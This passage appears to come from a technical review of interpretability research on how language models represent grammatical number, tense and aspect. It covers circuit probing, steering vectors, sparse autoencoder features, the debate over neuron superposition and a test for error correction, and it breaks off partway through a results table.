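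The model may also represent plural nouns with more than one feature, even if number lies along a single axis at the last token. Solinsky and Pakhomov, for example, describe a sparse autoencoder feature in Pythia-70M that mainly marks plural nouns for animate things.

### Separate circuits for subjects and pronouns

Number also determines the form of reflexive pronouns, as in "the consultants injured themselves". A model could use the same mechanism for verbs and pronouns, or a different one for each. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) compared how GPT-2 handles the two.

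Lepori and colleagues' method, circuit probing, looks for a small set of weights that computes a given property within one attention block or MLP. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a mask that switches some of them off. Training rewards masks that make the block's outputs similar for sentences with the same grammatical number and different otherwise, and penalizes masks that keep many weights. The weights that remain are the candidate circuit. To test whether the model relies on this circuit, they switch it off and leave everything else on.

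In GPT-2 Small, the circuits with the largest effects on verbs and on pronouns were both in the attention block of layer 6. Switching off either one made the model much worse at the corresponding kind of agreement, including in sentences with a distracting noun. Switching off random sets of weights of the same size did no harm. The two circuits overlapped very little, although attention heads 0, 3 and 7 seemed to matter most in both.

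Lepori and colleagues searched for a circuit that computes the number of a noun that is not the subject, such as "parents" in "the farmer near the parents", and found one in the first MLP. Switching this circuit off reduced subject-verb agreement nearly to chance. GPT-2 Small therefore seems to compute the number of all nouns with the same early weights, then use largely separate weights to apply it to verbs and pronouns.

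The result for verbs did not carry over to GPT-2 Medium. Lepori and colleagues found a pronoun circuit in its layer 7, but no single circuit whose removal substantially harmed subject-verb agreement. They suggest that several blocks may compute the subject's number redundantly.

Later work suggests the opposite. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) located the units that respond most to each of 67 English grammatical phenomena in seven open-weight models. The units for subject-verb agreement overlapped with those for pronoun agreement and determiner agreement ("this key", "these keys"). They found the same pattern in Russian and Chinese.

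A difference between the methods may explain part of the conflict. Circuit probing favors the smallest set of weights that is sufficient for the task. If a block has redundant weights, circuit probing could select one set for verbs and another for pronouns even if both sets can serve either purpose. Looking for the most responsive units doesn't require choosing between redundant parts. Running circuit probing several times on verbs alone and measuring how much the resulting circuits overlap would help test this explanation.

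Both results are about which parts of the model handle a property, so neither shows that a property is encoded along a single direction or that several properties are encoded along orthogonal directions. Different parts can write along the same direction.

### Tense and aspect

Klerings and colleagues compared the directions for tense (past, present and future) and aspect (simple, progressive, perfect and perfect progressive) in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. To get one vector per sentence, they summed the vectors of all its tokens and divided the sum by the square root of the sentence's length. They then estimated a direction for each tense and aspect with the variant of discriminant analysis described earlier.

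Probes identified tense and aspect well even from the initial token embeddings, before any layer had combined information from different words. A sentence's vector at that stage is a sum of token vectors, so a probe can succeed by detecting words such as "will" and "had". Some of the separation between tense and aspect may therefore arise because English marks them with different words and endings.

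The cosine of 0.02 mentioned earlier is for one pair of directions at layer 7 of Llama, "future minus past" and "progressive minus perfect". Klerings and colleagues also averaged the cosines over all such pairs, using the layers where steering worked best:

| Model | Average cosine | Corresponding angle | Typical cosine of random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.045 | 87.4° | 0.016 |
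| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.118 | 83.2° | 0.017 |

They describe the directions as almost orthogonal, which is a fair description of the angles. However, the average cosines are about three and seven times the typical value for random directions in spaces with this many dimensions, which suggests a slight overlap. The comparison is rough because a model's vectors don't spread evenly over all dimensions. The overlap could also come from meaning, since past tense and perfect aspect both often describe completed events.

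Klerings and colleagues also conclude that the directions for values within each property, such as past and present, are approximately orthogonal. They don't report cosines for these pairs, and such angles depend on where the zero point is. For example, past, present and future could lie at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which are orthogonal. Subtracting their average moves "past" to (0.67, −0.33, −0.33) and gives every pair a cosine of −0.5, although the distances between the points stay the same. Differences such as "future minus past" don't depend on the zero point, so the angles between tense and aspect are more meaningful.

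### Steering tense and aspect

They then tested whether the directions affect what the models write. At every step of generation, they added a multiple of a direction to the last token's residual stream at one layer. When the models could write any sentence, steering produced the intended tense without degenerate text in 94% of outputs for Llama and 96% for Qwen. The figures for aspect were 66% and 51%. Steering was harder when the prompt required a different form, such as when the model had to repeat a sentence exactly. The best result on such tasks was 73%, for tense in Qwen, and the worst was 18%, for aspect in both models.

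Steering often changed more than the intended property. Selectivity, the measure of clean edits described earlier, was below 50% on average, partly because steering sometimes failed altogether. The content also shifted, especially when the model could write anything. Steering Llama towards the present tense turned a sentence about the sun shining into one about a 25-year-old student. In a repetition task, steering "He has thought about this" towards the past produced "He had not thought about anything else". The tense changed and the perfect aspect stayed, but the added "not" and "anything else" changed the meaning.

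The effect of steering also depended on its timing. Steering just before the verb turned "It is snowing" into "It was snowing", while steering the final tokens throughout generation gave "It was a day…". Late or prolonged steering could make the text repetitive or leave a sentence without a verb. The quality of the text collapsed when aspect was steered in Qwen's freely generated sentences.

Klerings and colleagues suggest that the side effects may have occurred because the edits were too large. The choice of vector may also have caused them. Discriminant analysis gives a vector closer to the direction used to read a property than to the direction along which the model writes it, and adding a reading direction can change other properties even when the model stores each separately. The side effects therefore don't show that tense and aspect share dimensions with other features.

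In another test, they tried to move a sentence from present to past by subtracting the "present" direction as well as adding the "past" one. On average, the subtraction made steering less successful, by 4% in Llama and 12.5% in Qwen. Their explanations are contradictory. They attribute the lack of benefit in one place to the values being nearly orthogonal, but elsewhere they argue that removing the old value should have helped if the directions were truly orthogonal, so the directions may not be fully independent.

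This evidence suggests that tense and aspect lie on nearly orthogonal directions, which fits both the orthogonal-directions and superposition accounts. Klerings and colleagues did not include number, so the angle between number and tense in these models is still unknown. Estimating both directions from the same sentences, as differences of class means, would provide that angle and a better steering vector.

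## Grammatical number in sparse autoencoders

The experiments in the last two sections estimated the direction of a property that researchers had chosen in advance, such as number or tense. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead finds directions that recur in a model's vectors without being given any properties to look for, and researchers then work out what each direction represents. For nouns, this method finds directions for more than one kind of plural.

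### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE rewrites a vector h as a short sum of entries from a learned dictionary. A common version, called TopK, has three steps:

1. The encoder gives every dictionary entry a score, z = Wₑh + bₑ. Each row of Wₑ is a reading direction.
2. The top-k rule keeps the *k* highest scores and sets all the others to zero.
3. The decoder multiplies each remaining entry by its score and adds them up, ĥ = W_d z + b_d. Each column of W_d is an estimate of a written direction.

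Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) uses the main alternative, which replaces the top-k rule with a ReLU and adds a penalty to the loss that grows with the scores, so most scores end up at zero without a fixed limit on how many can be nonzero. Both versions are designed to prevent negative scores.

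Suppose a model represents "plural" along (1, 0) and "person" along (0, 1), so the vector for "men" is (1, 1). The dictionary has three entries, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), the encoder reads along the same three directions, and *k* is 1. The scores for "men" are 1, 1 and 1.41, so the SAE keeps the third entry and rebuilds 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) = (1, 1). With only the first two entries, the best it could rebuild is (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the loss would be 1. Training therefore rewards a "plural person" entry, even though the model has only two features, at right angles, in two dimensions.

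A dictionary full of overlapping entries doesn't prove superposition, because superposition is an assumption of the method. Templeton and colleagues justified their approach with the superposition hypothesis and accordingly chose dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million entries. These sizes are not counts of the model's features, and about 65% of the entries in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

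### Measuring agreement in Pythia-70M

Solinsky and Pakhomov trained SAEs on the output of each attention block and MLP in Pythia-70M, before it joins the residual stream. They reasoned that the stream is harder to interpret because it mixes the output of every earlier part of the model. They also trained SAEs on the embeddings (the initial token vectors) and on the output vectors that score candidate words. The SAEs explained 80 to 90% of the variance in nearly every part of the model.

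They tested four sets of sentence openings, in pairs that differ only in the number of one noun:

- a subject followed by a prepositional phrase, as in "The men in the park"
- a subject followed by a relative clause, as in "The dogs that the woman sees"
- a longer version of the second kind, as in "The birds that he's out in the woods looking for"
- an opening that stops inside the relative clause, as in "The lawyers that the minister", where the next verb must agree with "minister"

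Comparing "is" with "are" alone would not have been enough. A feature that affects "has" and "have", for instance, may have more to do with perfect aspect than with number. Solinsky and Pakhomov therefore used 367 verbs whose singular and plural forms are each a single token and are rarely nouns. For each verb they took

ln(P(singular form) / P(plural form))

and added up the results, giving more weight to likely verbs. A verb whose two forms have a combined probability of 0.1 counts four times as much as one with 0.0001. The score for an edit shrinks if the edit also changes how likely the model is to produce that verb, or any of the verbs, in either form. The total, called B, measures how strongly the model prefers singular verbs.

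To test a feature, they ran the plural sentence but gave the feature the value it has in the singular one, or the reverse. The feature's strength is the share of the difference in B between the two sentences that this change accounts for. If B is 1 for the singular sentence and −1 for the plural one, and removing a plural feature from "dogs" raises B from −1 to 0.2, the strength is 1.2/2 = 0.6.

Setting a feature can strongly affect a verb's number even if the model doesn't normally use that feature for agreement. One MLP feature strongly promoted plural verbs when Solinsky and Pakhomov set it at the end of sentences like "The dogs that the woman sees". But in unedited sentences, its value followed the number of the noun inside the clause ("woman"), so it can't be what makes the verb agree with "dogs". They therefore also required a feature's values to differ clearly between unedited singular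 and plural sentences.

### One hop, two hops or none

Information about the subject's number reached the verb prediction by three routes. In one of these, which Solinsky and Pakhomov call the zero-hop circuit, the subject is the last word so far, as in "The lawyers that the minister". The model can then predict the verb from the residual stream at the subject's position, without using attention to move number information from another word.

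In the one-hop circuit, attention copies number straight from the subject to the last token. For sentences with a relative clause, setting one plural feature of the subject to its singular value accounted for 75% of the difference in a plural-verb feature at the last token. This matches the proposed route, but the SAEs for this part of the model did not help find the shared "subject" feature that was expected to make the attention head pick out the right noun. Removing single dictionary features from the last token's query vector, which determines where the head attends, weakened the connection by more than half in 11.0% of cases, compared with 11.6% for random vectors.

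The two-hop circuit goes through the word right after the subject, such as "that". There, a singular feature and a plural feature have opposite effects on a third feature, which promotes plural verbs at the last token. Part of the circuit works as a double negative, because a plural subject suppresses the singular feature, which would otherwise suppress the plural-verb feature. Ferrando and Costa-jussà's patching in Gemma 2B also showed the word "that" acquiring the subject's number.

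The two-hop circuit also causes errors. When the main subject is plural, the model copies the plural-verb feature onto every token of the relative clause. In "The lawyers that the minister", the residual stream at the last token then holds a plural signal from "lawyers" and a singular one from "minister", although the next verb should agree only with "minister". Removing the plural-verb feature there strengthened the model's preference for singular verbs.

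At the output, the most important feature favors singular verbs such as "is" and "says". It seems to be on by default, and plural nouns act mostly by suppressing it. Features that directly promote plural verbs matter less.

### Is the singular just the absence of the plural?

With one exception, the sentence sets yielded no features that mark a noun as singular. The features that affected agreement activated strongly on plural nouns and weakly on singular ones. Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that Pythia-70M uses privative marking, which means that it marks plural and treats the absence of that mark as singular.

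They then tested every entry in SAE dictionaries for the embeddings of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows how many embedding features had a strength above 0.2, and the two strengths of the most important feature.

| Model | Sentence type | Features | Removing plural | Adding plural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | Prepositional phrase | 8 | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| | Relative clause | 8 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
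| | Inside the clause | 7 | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Prepositional phrase | 1 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| | Relative clause | 3 | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| | Inside the clause | 2 | 1.10 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Prepositional phrase | 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| | Relative clause | 2 | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| | Inside the clause | 3 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

The value of 1.10 means that removing the feature made the preference for singular verbs slightly stronger than with a real singular noun. In Pythia and Gemma, removing a plural feature had a larger effect than adding one, which Solinsky and Pakhomov take as further evidence that the singular is the default.

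Some results don't fit this account. Llama's main feature has the opposite asymmetry, since adding it had a larger effect than removing it. One Llama feature marks singular nouns, with a strength of 0.32 in both directions, and some singular-noun features also appeared in Pythia with the long relative clauses. The account applies only to nouns, because Pythia has both singular and plural features for verbs.

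In the earlier picture, singular and plural are at opposite ends of one axis, and a word without number, such as "quickly", lies halfway between "dog" and "dogs". With privative marking, "dog" and "quickly" are both at zero, so the negative half of the axis is free for an unrelated feature. The line from "dog" to "dogs" is the same in both cases, so Schiffman's axis-flipping experiments can't distinguish them.

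The missing singular features don't settle whether the model marks singular, because an SAE may not need a singular feature even when the model marks singular and plural in opposite directions. Suppose a model represents "noun" as (1, 0), then adds (0, 1) for plural and (0, −1) for singular. The vector for "dog" is (1, −1) and the vector for "dogs" is (1, 1). An SAE with separate features for noun, plural and singular needs two of them for either word. An SAE with a general noun feature of (1, −1) and a plural feature of (0, 1) needs only one for "dog" and two for "dogs", since (1, 1) = (1, −1) + 2 × (0, 1). The second SAE is sparser and has no singular feature, although the model marks both numbers.

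The difference between adding and removing is also hard to interpret. If later layers responded linearly, adding a vector and subtracting it would have equal and opposite effects regardless of the zero point. The asymmetry must therefore come from nonlinear steps later in the model or from the way B weights its scores. Perhaps Pythia predicts a plural verb only when several plural features are active together. Removing any one of them would then have a large effect, while adding one to a singular noun would have little. That explanation works less well for Gemma, which has the asymmetry even in the set where only one feature passed the threshold.

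Linguistic evidence still makes privative marking plausible. Solinsky and Pakhomov cite Joseph Greenberg's observation that when a language suspends number agreement because the verb comes first, the verb is singular. They also cite studies in which plural nouns produced more brain activity than singular ones, and suggest that the asymmetry comes from language rather than from the system that learns it. Pythia's main noun features are plural and its main verb feature is singular, which matches English spelling, where "-s" marks plural nouns and singular verbs. A more direct test would compare where singular nouns and words without number fall along the line from "dog" to "dogs".

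### Several plurals, or one?

The plural features in Pythia's embeddings respond to different kinds of noun. One is highest for people and organizations, such as "men", "farmers" and "companies", and another for objects, such as "lamps", "wires" and "buckets". Solinsky and Pakhomov call a third "religious/artistic", and its top words include "poems", "churches", "saints" and "textbooks". The words "writers", "artists" and "students" appear under both the first and the third. The third also includes the surnames "Davies" and "Richards", which end in "-s" but are not plural.

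One reading is that number and meaning overlap in the model itself. Pythia might have no single direction for number and instead encode plurals for people and objects along different directions, perhaps because the two kinds of noun tend to appear with different verbs.

Alternatively, the SAE may have split one feature into several. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a "punctuation marks" feature that splits into separate features for commas, periods and question marks.

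The third reading is that the model has one plural direction and separate features for meaning, and the SAE has combined them into entries such as "plural person". The earlier example with "men" shows why an SAE would do this. If "plural", "person" and "object" are at right angles to each other, the entries for "plural person" and "plural object" are (0.71, 0.71, 0) and (0.71, 0, 0.71). Their cosine is 0.5 only because both contain "plural".

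The strengths are evidence against simple splitting. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines splitting as what happens when narrower features that are rarely active together replace a broad one. Under simple splitting, each noun would have about one plural feature, so the average strengths of all the features should add up to about 1. Pythia's eight strengths for removing plurals in the relative-clause sentences add up to 3.6. Removing the object feature also had the same strength as removing the people feature (0.53), even though the example subjects are mostly people and animals.

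A single plural direction would explain both facts. In Solinsky and Pakhomov's notation, a feature's value is the dot product of the vector with the feature's written direction. If their edits used this value, every entry with a plural component would respond to any plural noun. For example, "men" minus "man" is (1, 0, 0), whose dot product with the "plural object" entry is 0.71. Subtracting that amount of the entry, 0.71 × (0.71, 0, 0.71) = (0.5, 0, 0.5), removes half the plural signal even though men are not objects. In general, the share removed is the square of the cosine between the entry and the plural direction, so strengths of 0.20 to 0.64 correspond to cosines of about 0.45 to 0.80. The calculation assumes that later layers read number linearly, and the weaker effects of adding plurals show that this is at best approximately true.

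Some features were nearly identical. Two plural-noun features in the first MLP had almost the same effects on everything later in the model, and two plural-verb features were active in all the same contexts. Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect that the SAEs had spuriously split features that should count as one. *A Geometric View* calls features that tend to be active together a "feature family", while *C²R* (2026) counts the duplication of one feature's direction across several entries as splitting. Under either term, counting each entry as a separate feature exaggerates how many features the model has.

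The larger models had fewer number features. Across all the sentence sets, Pythia had eight, Gemma three and Llama four, and in each of the larger models one feature was dominant. We would expect this if a lack of space forced small models to overlap number with meaning. But dictionary size could also explain it. Solinsky and Pakhomov's dictionaries of this type had 16 entries per dimension for Pythia, compared with about 7 for Gemma and 8 for Llama, and *Tree SAE* (2026) notes that larger dictionaries make splitting worse.

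These were Matryoshka SAEs, which should be less prone to splitting. Training requires the first part of the dictionary to rebuild the vector by itself, then a longer part, and so on. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso explain that this pushes general concepts into the early entries. All the number features in the three models are in the first quarter of their dictionaries, so they are probably among the more general features. Pythia still has eight separate plural features despite this training, which is some evidence that meaning affects how the model stores plurals.

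On balance, the third reading fits best. It explains the overlap between the features, and other methods have found a consistent plural direction, as Park and colleagues did in LLaMA-2-7B. A smaller part of the plural representation could still depend on meaning. Solinsky and Pakhomov could test this by averaging the difference between plural and singular separately for people, objects and artistic or religious nouns. If the three averages point the same way, there is one plural direction.

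Solinsky and Pakhomov caution that many of their dictionary entries are far from orthogonal. Two entries at an acute angle tend to be active together, because a vector that contains one also has a component along the other. An MLP might still be able to tell them apart, and Solinsky and Pakhomov say that nobody can trim the dictionary properly without a way to determine from the MLP's weights whether it does.

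### How far to trust the dictionary

SAEs recover features imperfectly even when every feature is a known direction, as in the artificial benchmark that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built. The best SAE detected features with an F1 score of about 0.88, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. Linear probes trained on labels scored 0.974. The SAEs fell short partly because they had 4,096 entries for 16,384 features, so they had to combine some.

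SAEs also make characteristic mistakes when one feature is a special case of another. *Tree SAE* illustrates feature absorption with a feature for women's names that stops responding to "Lily" once another entry handles that name. A general plural feature could likewise stop responding to "children", and would then seem to cover only some plurals, though the model treats them all alike.

As a control, Solinsky and Pakhomov trained SAEs on Pythia-70M with its initial random weights. These explained about the same share of the variance as the SAEs for the trained model. Common words recur often, so even an untrained model's activations follow a predictable pattern that an SAE can exploit. They estimate that an SAE could explain only about 6% of the variance in truly random vectors. That seems too low, because the 32 largest of 512 random coordinates contain about a third of a vector's squared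 length, and a dictionary of this size has room for every coordinate in both directions. But a third is still far below the 80 to 90% that their SAEs explained. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found features the model learned. The agreement experiments don't have this problem, because they measure effects on verb agreement, which an untrained model lacks.

Shi and colleagues describe a related control, in which other researchers trained SAEs but kept some of the weights at or near their random starting values. These SAEs scored 0.87 on a test of whether a language model can predict a feature's activity from a description, compared with 0.90 for normal SAEs. On one test of editing a model's behavior, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for normal SAEs. On another, an SAE with a frozen random decoder did much worse than fully trained ones.

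### Features shared across languages

In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Jannik Brinkmann and colleagues used SAEs to ask whether a model stores number, gender and tense separately for each language. They studied 23 languages in Llama-3-8B, whose training text was mostly English, and Aya-23-8B, which its developers built for those 23 languages. Unlike Solinsky and Pakhomov, they trained their SAEs on the residual stream itself, at the middle layer.

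For each language and grammatical value, they trained a linear probe on sentences from Universal Dependencies. They then estimated how much each SAE feature affected the probe's output and kept the 32 most influential features. Up to half of these were shared across languages. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 of the languages that mark grammatical gender. The overlap was similar in both models, so it doesn't seem to require a balanced mix of languages in training.

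To see how much the probes depended on shared features, Brinkmann and colleagues removed every feature that was influential in at least two languages. The probes' average accuracy in Llama fell to 61%, which they describe as close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features reduced it to 64%. The probes therefore relied mostly on a small set of features common to many languages.

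Different grammatical values shared some features too. The average overlap was 13.9%, but singular and masculine shared 40.6%. Brinkmann and colleagues attribute this to words that express both at once, such as the French pronoun "il" ("he"). The overlap measures how many features are shared, not the angles between directions. An SAE could easily learn a "masculine singular" feature for such words, just as it could learn "plural person", even if the model encoded gender and number along orthogonal directions.

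They next tested whether the features affect what Llama writes. For each concept, they picked one of the shared features by hand. While the model translated between English, French, German and Turkish, they set that feature to a multiple of its highest normal value at the last token. They then applied the probes to the translations with and without the edit. Changing a single feature was often enough to turn a singular into a plural or a present tense into a past, but this did not work for some concepts. The probe outputs for other concepts rarely changed.

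This is good evidence that one direction can control a grammatical property in several languages. It agrees with the Spanish results from Gemma and with Solinsky and Pakhomov's main plural-verb feature in Pythia-70M, which also promotes the French "sont" and the Portuguese "são" (both "are"). It is weaker evidence that the direction is separate from everything else, because the probes covered only a few grammatical properties. They could also miss small overlaps, as could Klerings and colleagues' selectivity measure.

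The edits also had to be unnaturally large, and Brinkmann and colleagues adjusted them for each concept and language. Some edits produced nonsense, such as endless repetition of one token. Some features that strongly affected a probe had much less effect on the text the model generated.

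## Whether trained networks use superposition, and where

A transformer could use superposition in the residual stream, in the hidden layer of an MLP, which has one entry per neuron, or both. In Llama-3.1-8B, the residual stream has 4,096 dimensions and each MLP has 14,336 neurons, so one could be in superposition without the other.

In late 2026 several researchers argued that superposition is rare or absent among neurons. Their evidence is often about single neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things. But *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* defines superposition as a property of a whole vector, not of a single neuron. Individual neurons could therefore be easy to understand even if the residual stream they write to holds features in superposition.

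### The case that researchers misread the early examples

Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) challenges an example of superposition that Cammarata helped to find. In the image classifier InceptionV1, Cammarata and Chris Olah had found a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons in the next layer. They took this to mean that the network was storing "car" in a combination of dog neurons, from which a later layer could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination, and knows of no other published circuit in which a feature is spread across neurons for other features and then recovered.

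Almost all the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had also seemed to respond to arbitrary mixtures of features. Cammarata retrained the network with newer architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and could then easily interpret 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated things.

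Cammarata's essay attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which the range of things a neuron detects grows in small steps. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The first and last look unrelated to someone who hasn't watched the neuron develop.

Cammarata gives preliminary estimates for the language model Qwen3-32B, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". Roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata acknowledges that these figures depend on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron that responds to both "keys" and "goes" might be counted as having one job, detecting a final "-s", or two, detecting plural nouns and detecting singular verbs.

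The InceptionV1 results weaken one well-known argument for superposition among neurons. They have no bearing on the residual stream, because the original InceptionV1 doesn't have one.

### How many neurons a model needs

Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), measures neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

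Tigges and colleagues also grouped each neuron's strong activations by the circuits they took part in. Most neurons had a single role, or one that mattered far more than the rest, but some were polysemantic. One neuron for Colorado, for instance, had a rare second role for "tornado". AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron. A judge model used these descriptions to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, although the comparison was with random text, a fairly easy contrast. Replacing a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description recovered 73% of the restorable damage from switching the neuron off.

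In reply, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, ran the sparsity test on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. For each model, the study measured how many neurons have to stay on for each token to keep the rise in loss at 2.9%. In all four families of dense models (those without experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed still rose:

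| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Goodfire's figure also omits the shared expert, which is active on every token. When inneratom-ai included it, Goodfire's rule kept about 18% of the active neurons, or 12% with all of them in a single ranking. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already grouped similar tokens.

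The reply shows that 7.8% is not typical, but it doesn't show that neurons are hard to understand. A model could use 286,000 neurons on a token even if each had one clear function. The comparison across sizes is also slightly biased against large models, because their loss starts lower and a 2.9% rise allows a smaller absolute change.

In the largest Gemma 3 model, about 286,000 of the needed neurons write to a residual stream with 5,376 dimensions, or about 53 neurons per dimension. No practical decoder could recover the separate strengths of all their contributions from 5,376 numbers. Many neurons must therefore contribute to the same features, or later layers do not need most of the contributions separately.

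### What a neuron adds to the stream

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what makes neurons fire and what neurons write. In *Part 2*, they describe a neuron as adding its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. Here, that vector is called the neuron's written direction.

One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for two seemingly unrelated topics, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and it promotes "John" in both cases. Its activation is negative in these cases, so it adds the reverse of its output vector. An automated description of when the neuron fires does not mention the name.

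In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled at Anthropic, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They identified the concepts with the J-lens, which estimates the words that a vector inside the model represents. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that the J-lens averages Jacobians (tables of how much each output changes with each input) over many token positions. They found that some positions add enough noise to corrupt the average. The 1% figure therefore depends on an imperfect instrument, which might miss a weak second concept.

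Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. Earlier work had suggested that a model's representations change from layer to layer. Both findings can be true, because the best direction for *reading* a property can change while the direction the model writes it in stays the same. For example, if a later layer changed the tense direction from (0, 1) to (0.6, 0.8), as in the earlier oblique code, the exact reading direction for number would change from (1, 0) to (1, −0.75). The model would still write number along (1, 0).

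Neurons that each write one concept make superposition in the stream *more* likely. Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 neurons, or 112 for every dimension of its stream. If even 1% of them wrote concepts that varied independently of one another, the stream would have to hold about 4,590 features in 4,096 dimensions. This argument would fail if nearly all the neurons wrote combinations of a smaller set of features. For example, a "Paris" neuron might write "France" plus "capital". Neither Goodfire's measurements nor Shone and Dunlap's rule that out.

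### Compression in the stream but not in the neurons

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects a typical transformer to use almost orthogonal directions to store extra features in the residual stream, but not in its MLP neurons. The claim covers only well-trained networks that are close to full capacity, since a network with spare capacity doesn't need compression. Linsefors gives four reasons, and the evidence for them is uneven.

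**Noise limits superposition but doesn't rule it out.** If 50 features are active along random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the interference in a reading is typically about √(50/4,096) = 0.11. If 32 layers in a row each read a feature and rewrote it, adding new noise of this size each time, the total would reach about 0.11 × √32 = 0.62, enough to confuse a feature that is present (1) with one that is absent (0). Superposition among the neurons would add more noise. However, a feature that stays in the residual stream doesn't have to be rewritten at every layer, and number seems to get from a subject to its verb in only a few steps. The toy models also showed that neurons can compute in superposition if features are rare enough.

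Strong interference in a small trained transformer's stream can have little effect on its output. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, studied a one-layer model that can complete "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". They calculated how strongly "IN" promotes each possible next token directly through the stream. The strongest connection was to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This connection can only make predictions worse, but other parts of the model counteract it, so its effect on the output is about a thousand times smaller than that of the most important connections from "IN". Across the model, the most influential helpful connections had at least ten times as much effect as any harmful one.

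**The stream needs compression more than the MLPs do.** This is the best supported of the four reasons. Every layer writes to the same stream, while each MLP has its own neurons, usually several times as many as the stream has dimensions. The model that Turner and colleagues studied has 4,096 possible tokens but only 256 stream dimensions. The "utions" example involves only tokens and the stream, so it doesn't depend on correctly identifying what the neurons represent.

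**Error correction is probably not worthwhile.** A network could compute in superposition if it kept removing the noise, but that would use up neurons. The experiment described below tests for such correction but doesn't measure how many neurons it would use.

VPD, a method from Goodfire, breaks a model's weights into simple components. It finds fewer active components in the MLPs than there are neurons, as we would expect without superposition. But a method that merges similar components or misses rare ones would also give a low count, just as the size of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary affects how many features it finds. Even an accurate count wouldn't show that each neuron represents a single feature, because a rotated code can mix features across neurons without superposition.

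Linsefors asks how a model can know more facts than it has neurons if its neurons are not in superposition. One possible answer is that the model uses combinations of neurons to represent facts. Shone and Dunlap found that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and that those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. For example, a "John" neuron can help with many facts about people called John.

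### A test for error correction

A network that computes with overlapping features must suppress small false signals while keeping real ones, which an activation function with a threshold can do. Suppose two features have orthogonal directions, and each has a neuron that outputs zero when its input is below 0.8. A change of length 1 along either direction gives that feature's neuron an input of 1, so it responds. A change of the same length halfway between the two directions gives each neuron an input of only 0.71, so neither responds. The network should therefore be more sensitive to changes along a single feature direction than to changes along a mixture of them.

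Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this prediction as follows:

1. Take the residual stream at layer 2 for the last token of a short text, and rotate it towards a chosen direction without changing its length.
2. Run the rest of the model and measure how far the stream has moved by the second-to-last layer. Small rotations have almost no effect, which researchers call an activation plateau.
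3. Find the angle at which the effect exceeds a threshold.
4. Repeat with mixtures of two directions in different proportions.

They fitted the results with the curve

|*x*|*ᵖ* + |*y*|*ᵖ* = 1

Here *x* and *y* are the sizes of the push along the two directions, each divided by the size that would end the plateau if the push were along that direction alone. If *p* = 2, only the overall size of the push matters, not how it is split between the directions. If *p* is larger, a mixed push must be larger than a push along one direction, by a factor of 2^(1/2 − 1/*p*) for an even mixture.

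The table gives the results for Gemma-2-9B, with the extra push calculated from the median *p*. The first three kinds of direction are candidates for features, and the last three are controls.

| Kind of direction | Mean *p* (95% interval) | Median *p* | Extra push for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means for a concept | 2.42 (2.29 to 2.62) | 2.30 | 4.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder entries | 2.28 (2.14 to 2.47) | 2.19 | 3.1% |
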